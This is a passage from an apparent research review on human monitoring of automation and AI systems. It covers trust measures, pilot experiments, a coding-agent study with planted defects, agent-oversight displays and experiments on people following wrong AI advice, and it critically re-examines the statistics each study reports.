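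In that experiment, trust had almost no effect on behaviour. People who trusted the AI more followed its right advice more often and resisted its wrong advice less often, but the standardised coefficients were only 0.06 and −0.05. A one-standard-deviation rise in trust went with a change of about one-twentieth of a standard deviation in behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger link. The correlation between scores on a questionnaire about trust and intention to rely, and agreement with the AI's advice, was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in agreement.

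Questionnaires about complacency give contradictory results. In the experiment with 40 undergraduates, those who scored high on complacency were worse at monitoring, whereas the 1993 study that Lee and See reported found the opposite.

Most trust scales also have no correct answer, so researchers can't tell whether a rating of six out of seven is too high or too low without comparing it with how well the system performs. To measure over-trust directly, they could ask operators to predict how many of the next 100 outputs will be wrong and compare the prediction with the true number. An operator who predicts 1 error when there are 10 over-trusts the system, whatever rating they give it.

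### Surprise and startle

Startle, unlike surprise, is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A loud bang can startle even someone who is waiting for it. An autopilot that quietly changes mode can surprise a pilot without causing this physical reaction.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tried to surprise pilots with a simulated stall, a loss of lift. Twenty pilots each faced the same stall once with a warning and once without. Before the unannounced stall, the researchers misled the pilots by telling them that the session had moved on to illusions of spatial disorientation. They also asked the pilots to read a sickness scale beside the throttle just as the stall began. Researchers can measure automation surprise in the same way, although the surprise in this study did not come from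 automation.

All 20 pilots said afterwards that they had not expected the unannounced stall. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.4 for the announced stall. Startle also rose, from 1.2 to 4.3, so the experiment did not fully separate surprise from startle. The pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond to the unannounced stall, compared with 2.0 for the announced one, but part of that delay may have come from looking at the sickness scale.

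People give ratings like these after the event, when they have had time to work out what happened and may misremember what they expected. An *expectation probe* avoids this by asking beforehand, for example, "What will the aircraft do when it reaches the next waypoint?" A wrong answer shows that the pilot has the wrong frame before any surprise occurs. The sensemaking account needs this evidence to avoid circularity. However, the question may also prompt the pilot to check.

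Mode-awareness questions test whether a pilot knows which mode the automation is in and what that mode does. A pilot may read the mode's name correctly without knowing that the mode will prevent the aircraft from descending.

### Eyes, skin and heart

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe an experiment by Sarter and colleagues in a simulated Boeing 747. Sarter's team put the autopilot in a mode that would stop the plane from beginning its descent. Only 4 of 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the display showing the wrong mode but did nothing.

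From eye tracking alone, those nine pilots would have appeared to be monitoring properly. The researchers also asked pilots how each mode behaved, to find out whether they understood what they had looked at. Eye tracking can also miss information that people pick up from the edge of their vision.

The eye-tracking recordings are imperfect. Dill and colleagues discarded low-confidence readings, and they could not reliably tell whether a pilot was looking through the windscreen or at the transparent display in front of it.

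Physical reactions are even less specific measures of surprise. Landman and colleagues found a larger increase in skin conductance, which rises with sweating, during the unannounced stall, but heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute in both conditions. Both measures respond to stress and mental effort as well as surprise, and recovering from a stall is demanding even when a pilot expects it. Pupils also widen with mental effort, but changes in light can have a larger effect, so pupil size is hard to interpret when someone looks back and forth between a dim panel and a bright sky.

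### Freeze and ask

Researchers usually test situation awareness by interrupting a simulation, hiding the displays and asking the operator questions. They might ask for the aircraft's current speed, what the automation is trying to do, and where the aircraft will be in two minutes. The simulator has recorded the true state, so they can mark each answer right or wrong. The best-known version is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique.

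Stopping operators during a task and asking them factual questions about it can catch errors they do not know they are making. If someone had asked the Royal Majesty's officers on the first evening where the ship's position was coming from, they would probably have answered, wrongly, that it came from GPS. They might still have scored high on a questionnaire that asked how aware they felt.

However, the test favours people who memorise readings over those who know where to find them. Someone who cannot recall the exact speed may have been able to check it in half a second. Participants can also infer from the questions what the researcher considers important, so someone who has just answered one about the autopilot's mode is likely to watch it more closely afterwards. Asking the questions at the end of the session avoids the interruption but relies on memory.

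### Small samples, frequent errors and suspicious participants

An experiment on first failures gets only one observation from each participant, because people who have seen the system fail know that it can and may watch it differently. More observations require more participants, and airline pilots are expensive to recruit.

The four pilots out of 20 who corrected the autopilot mode show how little such a sample can establish. The observed rate is p = 0.2 with n = 20. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

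(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

= (0.296 ± 0.200) / 1.192

or about 8 to 42 percent. The true rate among similar pilots could be one in twelve or two in five. Narrowing the margin to about 5 percentage points either way would take around 250 pilots. If a new display doubled the true rate from 20 to 40 percent, an experiment with 20 pilots in each group would detect the improvement less than a third of the time.

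Giving each participant many errors produces more data but makes the system unrealistically inaccurate. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86 percent accurate, but selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. At the model's natural error rate, a participant judging 16 reviews would have seen about two pieces of wrong advice. The participant's initial judgment would have been right in perhaps one of those cases, which is too few to calculate a useful self-reliance ratio.

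The higher error rate can change how people behave. The ideal observer from the previous section catches 84 percent of errors when half of all outputs are wrong, but would catch only 54 percent at this model's natural error rate of 14 percent. So an experiment with frequent errors may find people far more vigilant than they would be at work, even if they are equally able to recognise an error. The higher rate may have mattered less in the hotel-review experiment, where participants received no feedback during the main task and so could learn little about how often the AI was wrong.

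Participants may also expect a trick. Each crew in the NASA experiment flew about 20 flights, many with something unusual, so they had reason to be more alert than on an ordinary working day. Cover stories help, but a researcher can rarely use the same one twice on the same person.

People in online experiments may care too little about the task to check advice carefully. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed fee, so participants could earn very little by checking carefully. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or online workers. Someone who accepts wrong advice about a hotel review may be saving effort on a task with almost nothing at stake, and might check much more carefully in their own job.

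## Experiments on monitoring automated work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation less well when its reliability stays constant. In a flight simulation on a personal computer, 40 people steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

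After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently in both conditions. They could apparently recognise a failure when they looked, so participants with other tasks were probably not looking. This fits the attention model and deliberate economising equally well. The efficient monitoring doesn't refute Bainbridge's claim about long watches, because each session lasted 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could watch an uneventful display.

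One remedy is to hand the work back to the person occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this improved monitoring, whether the handover was based on a model or on the person's own performance. Farrell and Lewandowsky later reproduced the benefit with a simulated operator.

### Taking over from an expert system

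After operators notice a failure, they still have to respond to it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this response. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and compared versions that gave people different amounts of control. They measured how long people took to make decisions after the expert system failed, so the experiment has no detection rate to compare with the earlier results.

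People with low situation awareness were slower to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who approve a route only have to read it, without relating the readings to one another as they would to plan one. Endsley and Kiris inferred this explanation from the pattern of results, but it also fits the fault-diagnosis experiment in which people who lost a reliable aid became slower than people who had never had one.

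If operators miss errors because they are passive, a system that leaves them part of the work should be safer than one that does everything. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on several such divisions of work, and a later meta-analysis of the degree of automation pooled many more experiments.

### Noticing that a system has got worse

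Sometimes a system starts making more errors without failing outright. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Participants first worked through 60 to 100 screens to learn how reliable the aid was. They then checked its verdicts on another 100 and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. Its accuracy started at 75 or 90 percent and then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points.

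By the end of the 100 screens, a drop had to reach about 2.5 points with the 75 percent aid, and 4.6 points with the 90 percent aid, for participants to have an even chance of reporting it. This difference arose because people watching the better aid demanded more evidence before reporting a drop, so it doesn't show that good automation dulls people's senses. Demanding more evidence also led them to raise fewer false alarms. In the fitted model, a typical participant had a 31 percent chance of reporting a drop that never happened with the less reliable aid and a 9 percent chance with the better one.

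The participants were also right to be cautious. An aid that is 90 percent accurate makes 10 errors in 100 verdicts on average, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual. If its accuracy drops to 85 percent, it makes 15 on average, but 11 would not be unusual. Someone who counts every error will therefore often be unable to tell whether the aid is 90 or 85 percent accurate. These participants checked every verdict, and an operator who checks only some of a system's output has even less evidence.

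### A coding agent with hidden mistakes

The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* led to an experiment, published in October 2026, in which 36 people completed Python tasks with an AI coding agent. Most described themselves as intermediate programmers. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible failure for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. These defects were seeded errors, which researchers plant to see whether people catch them.

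Participants could hand over their work only after it passed a set of automatic checks. Visible failures made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem, while silent defects passed. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended, a mistake caused by writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". An overall catch rate therefore depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers planted.

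The researchers went through recordings of what participants did and sorted the 71 tasks by how far each attempt at checking got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
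| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only 6 of the 43 failures look like complacency in the everyday sense of not bothering to check. In 23 more, the participant did something that felt like checking but could not have exposed the defect except by luck. For instance, rerunning the billing example could not expose the refund mistake unless the example included the right kind of refund. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, without considering what those tests left out.

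These general checks may reflect a lack of skill or a wish to save effort. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort, which is the saving of effort that the checking inequality predicts.

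Participants' confidence gave little warning that they had missed a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Average confidence was 4.08 on the timetable task, which almost everyone got wrong, and 4.50 on the billing task, which most people got right. *Looks Fine to Me* also cites a 2026 study by Samuel Kaufman and others in which developers struggled to tell correct from incorrect AI output but remained confident.

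### After a visible failure

One interviewee recalled that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether visible failures have this effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that a failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success can undo the effect.

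The evidence for this difference is weak. Each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so only 12 people supplied the 24 tasks and only 6 supplied the 11. The two groups also faced a different mix of tasks, which matters because catch rates for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they estimated each task's difficulty from only 11 or 12 attempts.

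The reported counts do not agree either. The overall catch rate for silent defects that followed a visible failure was 40 percent of 35, or 14, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. The researchers' simplest statistical test gave a p-value of 0.023, the probability of a difference at least this extreme if the order had no effect. That value matches 13 of 24 in the first group, so the missing success probably belongs there. If the six people in the second group had fixed one more defect, the same test would have given about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

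The pattern also does not quite match what fading vigilance predicts. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. If the failure had made them more careful for a while, that rate should have risen and then returned to its earlier level. It rose to 50 percent, a small change for a group of 12 people, and then dropped to 9 percent. Fading vigilance does not explain why people would do much worse than before the failure, but chance or a harder mix of tasks could.

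A larger improvement came between rounds. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and their catch rate rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They did some extra checking in about 91 percent of tasks in both rounds, but in the second round they more often recognised the defect when they checked. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks.

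Feedback on missed errors may therefore help more than seeing an obvious failure, but there was no comparison group without feedback, so practice could have produced the same gain. One participant also concluded from the results that there "might be a trap in the questions", which the same person would be less likely to suspect at work.

### Time, gaze and heart rate

Software could ask a person to look again if it could detect a careless review as it happened. *Looks Fine to Me* tested several possible signals of careless review, and time spent was the clearest. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But part of the extra time came from repairing the defect and testing the repair, so requiring everyone to spend 11 minutes on each task would not necessarily get more defects fixed.

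Participants who fixed the defect spent 62 percent of the task not typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. Most other measures of keyboard and cursor activity, such as typing speed and how far the cursor travelled, did not distinguish the two groups. A monitoring tool that treated keystrokes as a sign of diligence could therefore have flagged the participants who fixed the defect as less diligent.

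Across all silent-defect tasks, participants looked at fewer points per minute when they succeeded (about 147) than when they failed (167). But 16 participants fixed one defect and missed another, and when the researchers compared each person's two tasks, the relationship reversed. These participants looked at about 7 more points per minute in the task where they succeeded. The first comparison mixes differences between people with differences in how carefully they were working, so a rule based on it could fail for any particular person.

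Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not reliably differ between tasks with correct code and those with faulty code, or between defects that participants fixed and those they missed. Signs of physical arousal declined over the session, probably as people got used to the laboratory. The measurements were averages over whole tasks, so they could have hidden a brief reaction when someone noticed a problem.

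Asking participants to rate their own checking worked better than the sensors. The 16 participants who found the defect in one task and missed it in the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they found it. People seem to have some idea of when they have checked more than usual, even though their confidence in the result hardly changes. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, and finding a defect may itself make a person feel thorough.

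### Summaries of what an agent did

An agent that works through websites can leave a record far too long for most people to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present this record, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

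In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, and the errors were the agent's own. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the youth price because it could not find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official site but decided to trust it anyway.

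These attempts measure the person and the agent together, so they do not show how much each contributed to the failures. Participants also noticed and accepted some of the errors they appeared to miss. One saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough.

The second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a text summary linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist showed the agent's assumptions and whether its answer met each requirement of the task. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked summary and 65 percent with the checklist. The best and worst results differ by only six judgments, and each display came with different tasks, which may account for the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. Several who accepted a wrong answer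 wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps without showing that the agent misread a price at one of them.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and added highlights and links between the two. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants made 35 correct judgments out of 48 (73 percent) with the ordinary display and 37 (77 percent) with the new one.

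Even this small gain came from wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both displays, but wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. So participants leaned towards accepting answers. An observer who could tell right from wrong answers as well as they did with the ordinary display (a d′ of about 1.5) would have caught about 77 percent of the wrong answers if the observer had known that half of all the answers were wrong.

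When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary one. The researchers describe this as faster error finding, but the confidence interval is also consistent with no difference.

More worryingly, participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. With the ordinary display, they were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in right ones (5.0), but with the new display they were about equally confident in both (4.7 for right answers). The increase in confidence in wrong answers is based on 11 missed errors per display, and its interval only just excludes zero.

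A possible cause is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. They did this by hand, but an automated version would probably use the same source. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Like the Royal Majesty's position alarm, the checklist was not an independent check. Asking a coding agent to check its own code can fail in the same way, because the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the defect.

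### What a language-model agent changes

In the 1993 experiment, people missed failures when they had other work and caught them when they did not. Participants in the coding experiment had one task at a time and still missed 61 percent of silent defects. Having no other work could not have helped them much, because nothing on the screen marked the code as wrong. They had to think of a case in which it might fail, try it, and recognise the result as a mistake. The coding experiment therefore tested whether people knew what to look for, in addition to the attention that the 1993 experiment mainly tested.

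The remedies therefore differ. In the 1996 experiment, returning control to operators for a while restored their monitoring, because they only needed to start looking again. Programmers who go back to writing some of the code by hand might also become more alert, but they would still miss the timetable defect unless they thought to test one class that starts exactly when another ends. Because advanced programmers had a higher catch rate, Bainbridge's worry about fading skills is more pressing for this kind of work than it was on the Royal Majesty.

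The flight simulation's automated routine failed to detect a malfunction, but Magentic-UI produced a plan, a record of its actions and supporting screenshots for its wrong answers. People used these both to find errors and to justify accepting them. Some users changed what they wanted after seeing what the agent had found, so what counted as an error could change during a task, whereas a missed malfunction in the flight simulation was always an error.

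Complacency after a long run of success is the finding most likely to recur, but these agent experiments barely tested it because participants had no chance to get used to a reliable system. The agent's code was wrong in four of every six programming tasks, counting visible failures, and its answers were wrong half the time in the third browsing study. Someone whose agent makes a subtle mistake once a month has far more opportunity to stop checking than these participants did, and would probably catch a smaller share of comparable mistakes.

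## Experiments on following wrong advice

Many systems only suggest a diagnosis, a grade or a target, and a person decides whether to accept it. Experiments on these systems can count both how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

### With and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared one group that did a simulated flight task with a computer aid and another that did it without one. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid was reliable but fallible, and that the gauges and map were always right.

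Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which some participants had an automated aid and others did not. Of the 100 events, the aid did not announce six that needed a response, and it gave a wrong instruction on six others. Participants with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted them.

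The aid still helped overall. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka gives an average of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would reduce the total number of correct responses only if it failed on more than about 20 percent of events. The totals also imply that the unaided group made almost no errors on the six events where the aid gave wrong instructions, so the aid probably caused nearly all the commission errors.

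Over-trust does not explain these errors well, because participants relied on the aid too much even though they thought it worse than it was. They estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

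### The AI label

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts correct a machine less readily than a colleague. Each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers saw one student's work, a list marking each of its five answers as right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. The grade was either too harsh, because four answers were right and the work deserved 8, or too lenient, because only one was right and the work deserved 2.

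The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's own grade and the deserved one. When the suggested grade was too harsh, the gap averaged 1.39 points if the suggestion was labeled as human and 1.59 if it was labeled as AI, a difference of 14 percent. The paper reports a difference of 22 percent, based on a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers and estimates the effect at 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50).

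Both figures are small compared with the error that remained under either label. Leaving the harsh grade unchanged would have produced a gap of 3 points, so teachers left roughly half the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. Because no group graded the work without a suggestion, the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggested 5 and how much from teachers' own views of what the work deserved.

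When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but teachers left more of the error in place than they did with harsh grades. The gap was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label. The paper's main finding, that the label affects how much teachers trust a suggested grade, therefore applies only to harsh grades.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and in both versions they rated the AI grader as less able, on average, than the human one. The effect seemed largest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

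### The effort of saying no

Rejecting advice is often more work than accepting it, because the person has to supply something better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Some had to enter the right figure for each one they rejected, while others only had to mark it as wrong.

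Workers who had to enter the right figure when they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for who they were and how long they took. In signal detection terms, the extra work acted like a higher penalty for false alarms, which raises the threshold for rejecting a suggestion. It may also have prevented some mistakes directly, because workers who looked for the right figure sometimes found that it was the one suggested.

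The kind of error affected the detection rate far more than the extra work did. Workers caught 82 percent of misspelt numbers and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 percent of errors that they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions.

Half the workers could also earn a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10 percent, but the bonus made no difference. This was a weak test of whether people try to save effort, because the bonus was worth only about 7.5 pence to a worker with an average chance of winning, on top of £1.95 for the task. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, although workers who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

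People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found something similar when 295 people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated. Among those who received advice labelled as AI, those more positive about AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Trust in humans made no such difference among those who received advice labelled as human.

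Both experiments favour people who distrust AI, because so much of the advice was wrong. The advice about faces was right only half the time, so it was worthless, and four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored their workers were wrong. With a system that errs once in a hundred cases, sceptics might do worse than enthusiasts, because the sceptics in that experiment also rejected more correct figures.

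### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Expertise does not reliably protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

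| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions, so differences between radiologists cannot explain the drop. But these figures do not measure how much worse wrong advice is than no advice, because nobody rated the same mammograms unaided and right suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. A radiologist who was unsure between two neighbouring categories might also reasonably have followed the suggestion.

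*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study that compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. They were about ten times as likely to make an accurate decision with correct advice, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with none. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions markedly reduced that gain.

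### Good advice that people ignore

In other experiments, experts use AI advice too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists received AI predictions, contextual information about the case, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

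The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist's reading of a scan and the AI's reading each make disease three times as likely. If the readings are independent, together they make it nine times as likely. If both rest on the same shadow, the second reading adds nothing, and disease is still only three times as likely. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight when it disagrees and become too confident when it agrees.

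People can give AI advice too little weight and still make less effort because of it. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants responded too little to AI predictions, but made less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers attribute the weak response mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Warning such people about AI errors could make their decisions worse.

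The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues fits this pattern, since participants were generally reluctant to change their first answers. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment seem to have done the opposite. This may be because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, or because a suggested category is easier to adopt than a probability, but no experiment described here varied these features to see which matters.

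### One set of mistakes, three error rates

How groups rank by their rate of following wrong advice depends heavily on the denominator, as a comparison by Kahn and colleagues shows. They compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from a survey in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, before and after seeing advice. They report that cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent.

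Those figures are 20 of 516 trials and 143 of 1,592. The totals match the counts of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The advice was wrong about half the time. In a regression limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

Even these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong and so agreed with the advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the main task were as accurate, excluding these people would roughly double the rates again for the public but hardly change them for the cadets.

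| Share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials with wrong advice after a right first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The practice scores suggest another reason for the difference. With two possible answers, a score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets also changed their answers less often in general, in 14 percent of trials compared with 23 percent. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The study is consistent with military education helping, but it did not test any training.

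Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion" in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure seems to result from how they counted. For the cadets, it amounts to 229 trials. The advice was right in only about 258, so they would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The count more probably includes everyone who had the right answer from the start and kept it.

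Figures from different experiments are even harder to compare, and they don't show that radiologists are more likely than cadets to follow wrong advice. The 65 percent in the 1999 flight task is the share of wrong instructions that people followed while busy with a joystick. The greenhouse gas figures include errors that workers would have missed without any advice, and the teachers' result is a distance on a grading scale. The share of advice that was wrong also ranged from about 12 percent in the flight task to 100 percent in the teacher experiment, and even an ideal observer catches more errors when errors are common.

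Comparisons within an experiment avoid most of these problems, because everyone faces the same task and errors. They are therefore a better guide to which remedies work.

### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples and judged whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 samples and was always wrong about the ten with one particular mix, such as 40 percent dark and 60 percent light. Errors on those ten samples measure how often people accepted wrong advice. Errors on the mirror-image mix, where the AI was right, roughly indicate how often they rejected correct advice.

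| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the mirror-image mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 5% |
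| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 13% |

In the first two experiments, warnings made people less likely to accept wrong advice, with little or no increase in how often they rejected correct advice. The first experiment's evidence for stressing errors over accuracy is weaker than it looks, because the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ reliably. In the third experiment, the warning that had worked in the second made almost no difference. Pooling the second and third experiments gives error rates of about 24 percent with the warning and 32 percent without it. This benefit is modest, and people who received the warning still erred far more often than people who received no advice, whose error rate was 4 percent.

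Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. In the third experiment, those who had seen the warning made errors on 15 percent of the critical samples, compared with 24 percent for those who had not and 6 percent for people who had never had advice. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without advice, and Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment alone does not establish that the warning had this effect.

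In the first experiment, participants who received no information about the AI's accuracy still knew that it made mistakes. They estimated that 22 percent of its recommendations were wrong, when the true figure was 17 percent, yet they followed the wrong advice most often. As in the flight task, people relied too much on a system even though they did not overestimate its accuracy. Having a sense of the overall error rate did not help them recognise which recommendations to doubt.

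More specific training worked better in a second flight experiment that Skitka reports, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. All knew the aid was fallible. Students told they could check its advice averaged 3.8 commission errors out of a possible 6. Those told they must check it averaged 3.3, which was not a reliable improvement. Students taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them averaged 2.6. None of the training reduced omission errors, and displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction reduced neither kind. Skitka does not report whether the trained students also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

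Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The teacher experiment did not test any training, but Skitka's result supports this view for commission errors.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice should make them less likely to accept wrong advice, because they have already looked at the evidence and can compare the advice with their own answer. It should also make them more likely to reject correct advice, since people tend to defend an answer they have given. The net effect would depend on how often the advice is correct.

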